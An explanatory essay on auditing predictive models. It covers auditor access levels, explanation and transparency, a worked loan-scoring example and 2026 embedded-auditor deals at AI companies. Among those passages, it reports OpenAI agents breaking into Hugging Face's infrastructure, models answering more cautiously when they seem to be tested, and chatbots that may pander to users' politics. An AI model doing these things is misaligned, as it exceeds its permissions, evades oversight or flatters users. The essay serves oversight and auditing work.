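# Auditing predictive models: giving auditors access and explaining complex models

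## What separates access to a model from an explanation of it?

A predictive model is a computer program that turns facts about a case into a forecast. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay, and courts in the United States use them to estimate who will be arrested again after release. Regulators, researchers and the people affected have good reason to check these forecasts, and there are two ways to do it. The provider, meaning the organisation that builds or runs the model, can let outsiders inspect and query the model, or somebody can explain the model's behaviour in terms a person can understand. Writers often call both "transparency", although each can exist without the other.

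### A lender's model

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on small loans. The model takes four inputs about each applicant, which engineers call features: monthly income, existing debts, postcode and years in the current job. It computes a score from these features. The lender then applies a fixed rule, approving applicants who score 500 points or more and refusing the rest.

The simplest version of the model is a sum that a clerk could do on paper. Everyone starts with 400 points. The model adds 5 points for every €100 of monthly income and 10 for every year in the job. It subtracts 5 for every €1,000 of debt, and another 20 if the applicant lives in one of the postcodes where many past borrowers defaulted. An applicant who earns €2,800 a month, owes €12,000, has been in the same job for three years and lives in a listed postcode scores 400 + 140 − 60 + 30 − 20 = 490, so the lender refuses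 the loan. The multipliers in this sum are the model's weights. A training program, rather than anyone at the lender, set them by finding the values that best separated borrowers who repaid from those who didn't in the records of old loans.

The lender could also use a neural network, which passes the same features through several layers of intermediate sums to produce a score. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with each applicant while the weights stay fixed. Even a small network can have thousands of weights, too many for a clerk to follow the sum or say what any single weight is for.

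*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit, roughly, as a systematic, independent check of a model against a standard fixed beforehand. The auditor of the lender's model is a person or body independent of the provider. Companies also run internal audits, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't see these as credible or independent. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that a product team checking its own work is doing an "evaluation" instead, and adds that even a good audit only produces information, which a regulator, a court or the public still has to act on.

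One common standard is the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions:

fairness gap = | approval rate in group A − approval rate in group B |

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, express this gap as the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups. If the lender approves 620 of 1,000 applicants born in the country and 470 of 1,000 born abroad, the gap is |0.62 − 0.47| = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. A gap can arise even though place of birth is not among the lender's four features, because people born abroad may be concentrated in the listed postcodes. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, warn about such stand-ins and conclude that somebody has to record the sensitive characteristic to test for its influence. The 15-point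 gap doesn't show what caused it or whether it is unlawful.

### A permission and a product

Access is a permission given to a particular party on particular terms. One auditor might be allowed to send the lender's model 2,000 invented applications and record the scores, while another might also be allowed to copy the weights. Each application, together with the output it returns, is a query. Black-box access covers only queries. White-box access also covers the weights and activations, and outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data and internal documents. The access a party gets depends a good deal on who that party is. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own teams may see everything. Even full access to the weights does not provide an explanation, since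 someone with no technical training could receive the whole file and still not understand the model.

An explanation is something somebody makes for a reader. Doshi-Velez and colleagues define it as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a conclusion. They want it to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently.

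Changing any one of several factors would get the refused applicant approved. With €2,000 less debt, the score would reach 500, which is enough for approval. One more year in the job would also be enough, as would a move to an unlisted postcode, which would bring the score to 510. The lender could therefore truthfully mention only the debt and leave out the postcode.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that explanation is "distinct" from transparency. An explanation of a machine's decision doesn't require tracing bits through the machine, just as people accept a human's reasons without tracing signals through neurons. For example, an auditor can test whether race affected a loan decision by running the application again with only the race changed. If the decision changes, they consider that a sufficient explanation for the law, and the provider doesn't have to reveal its trade secrets.

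This seems right, but it has two limits. Someone has to run the altered application through the model, so producing an explanation usually requires access, even if the person reading it has none. The test also finds nothing when the sensitive characteristic is not one of the model's features. Changing the applicant's place of birth does not change the lender's score, yet the 15-point gap remains.

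### Four combinations

"Black box" is a confusing phrase because it covers two different problems. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) notes that a model may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary, and some models are both. Since a model can have either property without the other, the lender's model could be any of four kinds: secret and complex, secret and simple, open and complex, or open and simple.

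A company that scores credit could publish its scorecard, which would make the model open and simple. For example, the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, has introduced a score that it describes as the sum of twelve criteria, each worth a number of points that people can add up themselves. The old method used around 250 data points, according to the law firm PwC Legal. Under the new one, a clean payment record alone brings 264 of the maximum 999 points.

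Some consumers still don't understand their new SCHUFA score. The German consumer federation vzbv reviewed cases that reached advice centres between March and May 2026. In vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), people report that they cannot tell why their rating fell, and that specific enquiries brought only general replies. One person asked what a home had to do with finances. These are striking cases that advisers wrote up, and vzbv says nobody can infer from them how common the problem is. Still, they suggest a limit to this kind of openness, since a person can add up twelve numbers correctly and not understand why moving house should count against anyone. Many companies also still use older scores. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about a quarter of the companies that used the older industry scores had switched, with about half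 expected to have done so by the end of 2026.

Suppose the lender instead publishes the neural network, which is too complex to follow. Rudin points out that this still helps, because outsiders learn which variables the model uses and what form it has. An auditor can also run it on as many applications as the budget allows and measure the fairness gap without understanding the weights. But a refused applicant learns very little from the published model. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has ruled that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

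Researchers disagree about whether a lender gains much from using the network. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, argue that lenders who stay with simple scorecards give up predictive power. They say lenders stay partly because auditors know how to read a scorecard and because its score is a sum that a customer can follow. Rudin argues that on well-structured data with meaningful features, the difference in accuracy between simple and complex models is often negligible.

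A lender that keeps its model secret can still send refused applicants a letter with reasons, so a model can be closed but explained. The applicant may learn something useful from the letter but cannot check it. Outsiders can also try to explain a closed model. The best-known attempt concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a stand-in model can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. Verma and colleagues cite the same investigation as an audit that revealed racial bias. The two readings are compatible, because a model can produce unequal results without taking race as an input, and evidence of unequal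 results therefore does not establish whether COMPAS uses race.

For the defendant, COMPAS is often closed and unexplained, the worst of the four positions. Rudin thinks the model is probably not complicated, and reports that three short rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest equally well. The harm here comes from secrecy alone. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. It also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, over half of all forms contain an error, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation has little chance of finding it.

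A very simple model is hard to keep secret because others can easily reverse-engineer it from its outputs. As Rudin notes, this gives a provider that wants secrecy a motive to make the model more complicated than it needs to be.

### Transparency, explainability and auditability

Researchers use the terms for access and explanation in conflicting ways. Verma and colleagues distinguish three terms. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. Explainability means making those processes understandable to humans. Auditability is the capacity of a system and the organisation around it to be independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable.

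Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the field by the questions people ask. Interpretability concerns how the model works or how it produced one output. Transparency concerns how people designed, tested and govern the system. Traceability concerns what records an investigator will need. Mittelstadt warns that these terms have no broadly agreed definitions and that other authors may contradict the ones given here.

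Whether publishing a model's weights makes it transparent depends on the definition of transparency. If a lender publishes every weight of its neural network and nothing else, it becomes more transparent by the definition of Verma and colleagues. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of transparency in language models, also counts disclosed parameters as part of transparency. In Mittelstadt's usage, publishing the weights addresses an entirely different question. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines transparency as understanding how the model works, so by that definition the network is as opaque as before. In the strictest sense, a person must be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Lipton applies this test to supposedly simple models too, so a scorecard with thousands of entries could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

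Even specialists confuse the terms "explainability" and "interpretability". The book chapter *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) credits Lipton with a scheme that uses "explainability" as the umbrella term, which a footnote added after publication corrects to "interpretability".

Official texts are no more consistent about how transparency relates to explanation. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics. *Recital 72* of the EU's AI Act ties transparency to whether the organisations that deploy a high-risk system can understand how it works. Busuioc et al. (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, object that once explanations replace transparency, the provider decides what outsiders see and no outsider checks the provider's account.

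Verma and colleagues hold that auditability does not require explainability, yet their chapter also calls the lack of explainability a significant barrier to auditing. Both claims are probably true, but for different standards. An auditor can verify that the fairness gap stays below 5 points by querying the model and doing arithmetic, but verifying that postcode is not standing in for place of birth requires some account of what the model does with postcodes. Auditability also differs from access. A lender may keep thorough logs and documents that make its model fully auditable, yet give no auditor access.

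Some auditing methods fall between giving access to a model and explaining it. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) lists the methods then available for telling whether a system behaves as promised: disclosure of data, process and code; interpretable models; inspection of a finished model's outputs; measurement of performance before and after release; and properties guaranteed by design. Measurement and guarantees don't require anyone to understand the model. The paper observes that disclosure of how the provider built a system can point to where a problem might be, while monitoring can show that there is one.

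Measurement also has limits. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had already noted that statistical evidence cannot assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. An auditor with 2,000 queries may establish the lender's 15-point gap but still be unable to explain the lender's decision to the applicant with 490 points. That applicant may receive an accurate letter about debts and never learn that the gap exists.

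## What can an auditor be allowed to see, and what do companies allow?

An auditor who can only send invented applications to the lender's model can measure the 15-point gap. Finding its cause may require the model's weights, the old loan records, or an interview with the engineer who chose those records. The lender usually decides what access to give before testing starts, which limits what the audit can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible kinds of access into levels. It mostly concerns language models, which are predictive models that forecast the next fragment of a text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

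### What each level gives the auditor

With black-box access, the auditor can run a standard set of test cases, write difficult inputs by hand, or use a program to search for inputs that produce bad outputs. Queries are a weak way to find rare failures because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues add that a provider who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also can't tell which part of a system produced an answer. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model itself or from a filter added to a model that would have complied.

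Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and the agreement determines how much the auditor sees. Commonly, the auditor sees the probability that a language model gave to each possible next word, whereas a black-box auditor sees only the word it produced. These probabilities can reveal that the model nearly answered a request it refused, and the auditor can use them to guide the search for failures. A provider might also share some of the model's activations.

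White-box access lets an auditor see a model's weights, activations and gradients, and retrain the model. Gradients measure how much a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy the weights. In their comparison of techniques, the only difference between the two is whether the auditor has a copy of the weights, so a remote auditor could run every test that an auditor with a copy could run.

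In some of these tests, the auditor searches for failures with a program that follows the gradients, which needs far fewer attempts than one that guesses. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few new examples to see whether an ability that the provider tried to train away comes back. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. A black-box auditor, who can't retrain the model, would have seen only its refusals.

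The auditor can also study the activations directly. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If a black-box auditor looks for pandering answers and finds none, that is only weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander. A white-box auditor can train a detector to predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the detector fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence, although a better detector might have succeeded, and Casper and colleagues concede that the methods are imperfect. On the lender's neural network, a detector for place of birth would probably succeed to some degree, because postcode is an input and is correlated with place of birth. The auditor would then have to find out whether the network uses that information. Experiments are needed to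 show how much this access adds in practice.

Outside-the-box access is separate from access to the model itself. It can include training data, documents, source code, details of how the provider uses the model, and the results of internal tests. Auditors need it to check the training data even if they have all the model's weights, but it doesn't let them query the model. The documents often show auditors where to look for problems. For example, an auditor who knows that a provider trained a model on judgements from an unrepresentative group of people can test for that group's biases first. Researchers who inspected widely used public training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

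Auditors can also be given access to a company's staff. When METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, reviewed a 2025 pilot risk report by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

Casper and colleagues surveyed auditing techniques and argued for giving auditors more access. They did not measure what auditors find with each level of access, and three of them worked at Apollo Research, an auditing organisation that has since sought such access. They reported that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading companies' closed models had received only black-box access and limited documentation.

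### What providers fear, and what the safeguards cost

Providers have reasons to refuse access. A competitor could learn trade secrets from an auditor's notes. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without the provider's safeguards, and nobody could recall the copy. Training data and usage records may also contain personal information, as the lender's file of old loans does. Some companies have also argued that deeper access is unnecessary. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying over the draft AI Act in 2021, told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

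One safeguard is an interface that runs the auditor's code on the provider's servers and returns only the results, which gives the auditor de facto white-box access. In one variant, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them for the provider to run on the real ones. This variant protects personal data as well as the model's weights.

It is hard to decide which results are safe to return, because some reveal what the provider wants to keep secret. Suppose the lender will not reveal the weights of its simple scorecard but does tell the auditor how much each feature contributed to a score. The auditor learns that debts of €12,000 took off 60 points, divides 60 by 12, and gets the secret weight, a loss of 5 points per €1,000 of debt. Casper and colleagues warn of the same problem in neural networks, where the product of a weight and an activation may let someone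 reconstruct the weight. A provider therefore has grounds to object to some requests, and the auditor needs someone other than the provider to settle the dispute. The auditor also can do only what the interface supports, and Casper and colleagues regard building an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once as an unsolved research problem.

A second safeguard is a secure room at the provider's premises, where the auditor can work on the model itself. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Auditors can work more freely in a secure room than through an interface, but they have to work in person, often on the provider's equipment and among its staff. In September 2026, Krywko interviewed two critics of this arrangement for *Can independent AI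 auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects auditors who join the Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all, since even a million documents are useless with nobody to explain them. Talking to the provider's staff, however, probably carries some of the same risk of becoming too friendly to criticise them.

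Finally, providers can bind auditors to secrecy, as companies do with financial auditors. In the United States, financial auditors sign non-disclosure clauses, agree terms with each client and follow legal rules on conflicts of interest. Secrecy may stop an auditor from disclosing something important. But financial auditors follow common standards set by a public oversight board, and government agencies enforce the rules, whereas an AI auditor works mostly under a contract with the company it is checking.

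Casper and colleagues argue that auditors under such duties might leak no more than employees do, and perhaps less, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. But auditors can also be attacked, and METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. The stolen key was a small loss, but a theft of unreleased weights from an auditor holding a copy would severely harm the provider. The case for keeping the weights on the provider's servers looks strong, and Casper and colleagues say that auditors could still run every type of test.

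### Practice up to the summer of 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access the company gave outside testers. They could query early versions of a model before release, and those who tested for cyberattack or biological risks could try versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this was black-box access with a little grey-box access, plus a selection of internal test results.

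Auditors can be limited by infrastructure as well as permission. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the big AI companies have the infrastructure to run them. The reviewers' comments led OpenAI to change the procedure, but OpenAI still designed and ran the experiments itself.

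Then some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an outside investigation in August 2026. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and received more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions. They praised the access they got.

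Six days is a short time to examine a thousand logs. Logs are also outside-the-box material, a record of past behaviour. To find out why an agent broke in, an investigator would want to run it again with one circumstance changed, and can't do that with a log.

Auditors who wanted to start testing earlier used the breach as their main example. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and no test of the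 model will reveal those risks.

Apollo's remaining objection is that models may notice when someone is testing them. Some evidence supports this. Krywko reports an experiment from August 2026 in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and changed who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user.

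Apollo is plainly right about timing, since nobody can test a final version that does not exist yet. But auditors inside OpenAI would not necessarily have prevented the breach, since OpenAI's own staff were already there and had not prevented it. Apollo also had an interest in the conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded auditor, one who works within the company during development.

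### Embedded auditors

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside auditors inside the leading AI companies, with access comparable to what the companies' own risk teams have. Also that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The companies usually call these people "evaluators" or "assessors".

Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set out what they thought such an arrangement needed in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for:

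- auditors with full editorial control, no other significant business with the AI companies and no payment that depends on the findings;
- several auditing organisations at each company, with different expertise and freedom to say where they disagree;
- openness about methods, findings and access, with redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property;
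- protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The last condition includes candid one-on-one conversations with staff, which is close to what Chiodo wants. Casper, Steinhardt and a member of METR's policy staff signed the letter, so some signatories were asking for terms under which they or their colleagues would work. That is a reason to read the letter as an opening position in a negotiation, though most of its conditions would sound ordinary to a financial auditor.

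OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants auditors to check its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Auditors would assess whether the evidence is sound and whether staff kept to the conditions. OpenAI offered grey-box access for tests of its safeguards.

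Anthropic was the first of the two to announce an embedded team. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, it said it had started to give METR "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, METR has no legal right to be there and relies on Anthropic's agreement.

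"Employee-like" access does not correspond to any of Casper and colleagues' levels, because it depends on what the company lets its own risk staff open. If those staff can read internal reports and query unreleased models but can't retrain them, the auditor has wide outside-the-box access but not much white-box access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the announcement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

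METR soon used internal information to disagree with part of a company's risk assessment. In August 2026 Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. Anthropic gave METR a private version of that report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An auditor who could only query the models would have had little basis for disagreeing, because the question was how much the models were speeding up work inside the company.

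### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the company's description of each, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add the auditors' accounts. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through its training.

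| Auditor | What it examines | What OpenAI agreed to show | Duration and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, researchers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Model internals, which it studies with its own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
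| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a test of OpenAI's monitoring may follow |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; raw chains of thought; selected tests and transcripts | Six weeks from early December; a public report, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

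Goodfire comes closest to white-box access but is the least like an independent auditor, because it writes mainly for the people whose work it examines. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire apparently turned down. The other three seem to get black-box or light grey access to more models than the public can use, and a good deal of outside-the-box material, which is still a real advance on 2025. METR can sample checkpoints from the middle of a training run, which partly answers Apollo's complaint about final versions.

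It isn't what Altman pledged, though. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but makes the same objection, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

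OpenAI and Apollo were in dispute over their arrangement within three weeks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI now took the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" during the talks. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access on offer "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

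Chen's word "initial" does not seem to reconcile the two accounts. OpenAI had always described the work as having stages, but its announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, offers Apollo selected models and checkpoints, in the plural, for the first stage. Apollo also planned to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that tough tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Access to one part of one model's training could help test the first claim but would provide very little evidence about internal use. If Meinke's description of the offer is accurate, Nightingale's conclusion seems hard to avoid. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) likewise reports the concern that Apollo could end up without a definitive finding. As of 5 December, OpenAI and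 Apollo were still talking.

Six weeks before the agreement, Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded audits "may not amount to much" if auditors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

### Who decides what the auditor publishes

The public can learn nothing from an audit even when the auditor has excellent access. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI reviewed and approved auditors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contracts treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential.

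Amodei's September proposal was more generous. Auditors could publish, and Anthropic could redact sensitive material but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thought that reserving any right to redact in a first proposal meant "you've already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) gave the sceptics some support. It reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside auditors could publish, because they were concerned about trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's summary, Reuters relied on two people familiar with the talks and on documents it examined, and both companies were still pressing for strict editorial limits on 5 October. The companies also discussed having employees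 accompany the auditors, and barring members of one team from working at rival companies at the same time. Anthropic replied that auditors with whom it had an established relationship controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it acknowledged reserving a right to approve reports by new auditors. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports, and said that it removes confidential information and lets auditors say publicly when the changes are substantial.

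Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. In the Ukrainian account *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) reports that the company gave up any veto. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

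The first big test of redaction at Anthropic came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, though the two sets of terms may belong to separate agreements. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

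This is useful because readers know roughly what is missing, but they still can't check the reasoning. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would help most.

OpenAI's agreements contain similar restrictions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though outsiders know least about these models. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, a board-level body of the OpenAI Foundation. Apollo can't publish anything learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. According to Constantin, OpenAI's principles also give companies time to fix problems before an auditor publishes them, which makes sense for a security hole but less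 obviously for a finding about past conduct.

Even without a formal right, a company can influence a report by commenting on drafts. The Hugging Face investigators acknowledged changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after OpenAI commented. They also said the report left out nothing relevant to their conclusions, except where they had marked an exclusion. Both statements can be true, but readers cannot tell how much the changes in emphasis mattered.

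### The White House deadline

All of these agreements are voluntary, and so is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have now agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

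OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible. The commitment to "hire an external auditor" is easier to meet than Altman's pledge, since a company could hire an auditor and give it only query access. The companies have also set no deadline for an auditor to finish its work.

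## How does an auditor question a model by experiment?

An auditor can learn a good deal about a model by sending it planned queries, without reading its weights. A probing experiment is a set of such queries in which the auditor changes the inputs in a controlled way to test a claim, such as that postcode makes no difference to who gets a loan. Some experiments also need realistic inputs, or records of what later happened to the people the model scored, and a provider may refuse to supply these even when it allows queries.

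### Paired applications

Economists used paired tests on human employers before anyone used them on language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) trace the method to a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

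To test the lender's model in the same way, an auditor makes two copies of each application that differ in one feature, submits both, and counts the pairs in which the decision changes. Suppose the auditor submits 2,000 applications twice each, first with an unlisted postcode and then with one from the lender's list of high-default areas. Income, debts and years in the job stay the same. The listed postcode changes an approval to a refusal in 120 pairs and a refusal to an approval in 40. In the other 1,840 pairs, the decision stays the same.

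The neural network can produce the 40 new approvals because the effect of a postcode may depend on the applicant's other features. The points version of the model could not, since it takes 20 points off everyone in a listed postcode.

McNemar's test checks whether a split of 120 to 40 could easily be chance. If a listed postcode helped as often as it hurt, the auditor would expect about 80 changed pairs in each direction. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

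(120 − 40)² / (120 + 40) = 6,400 / 160 = 40

If the two directions were equally likely, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 40 is very strong evidence that listed postcodes hurt more often than they help. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 39.0 here. The statistic leaves out the unchanged pairs, but the auditor needs them to calculate the size of the effect, which is a net loss of 80 approvals in 2,000 applications, or 4 percentage points.

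McNemar's test detects only whether decisions change more often in one direction than the other. If the split had been 80 to 80, the statistic would have been zero, even though changing the postcode would have changed the loan decisions for 160 people. When a model always gives the same output for the same input, a single changed decision proves that the feature affects that decision. It therefore makes sense to report the number of changed pairs as well as the statistic.

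Postcodes clearly affect the lender's decisions, but this does not by itself show unlawful discrimination. The auditor changed postcodes, not places of birth, and the experiment does not show who lives where. The lender may also have a legitimate reason to use postcodes. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick give the example of a moving company whose hiring model receives both an applicant's gender and their ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated, but under US law the company might defend its use of lifting ability as a business necessity. The lender could similarly argue that borrowers in the listed postcodes default more often, and the paired test provides no evidence for or against that claim.

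A paired test can miss discrimination. Changing place of birth, for example, wouldn't change the output of the lender's model, which doesn't use it. In a 2020 essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argue more broadly that experiments can underestimate discrimination, because an auditor can easily change a name but few other aspects of something as complex as ethnicity.

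### Random replacement

In a paired test, the auditor picks the two values to compare. Datta and colleagues devised a measure called quantitative input influence, which instead replaces a feature with random draws from the population. Its formula is:

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Here ι(i) is the influence of feature i, the feature under test. Q is the quantity the auditor wants to explain, such as the approval rate for one group or the fairness gap between two. X is the real applicants, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same applicants after the auditor has replaced only feature i with a value drawn at random from the population. The auditor computes Q before and after the replacement, and the difference is ι(i).

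Suppose the moving company's model approves 20% of the women who apply. The auditor replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random draw, and the number approved does not change. When the auditor randomises lifting ability instead, women's hiring goes up by 20%. The model therefore uses lifting ability and not gender, although both are correlated with its decisions.

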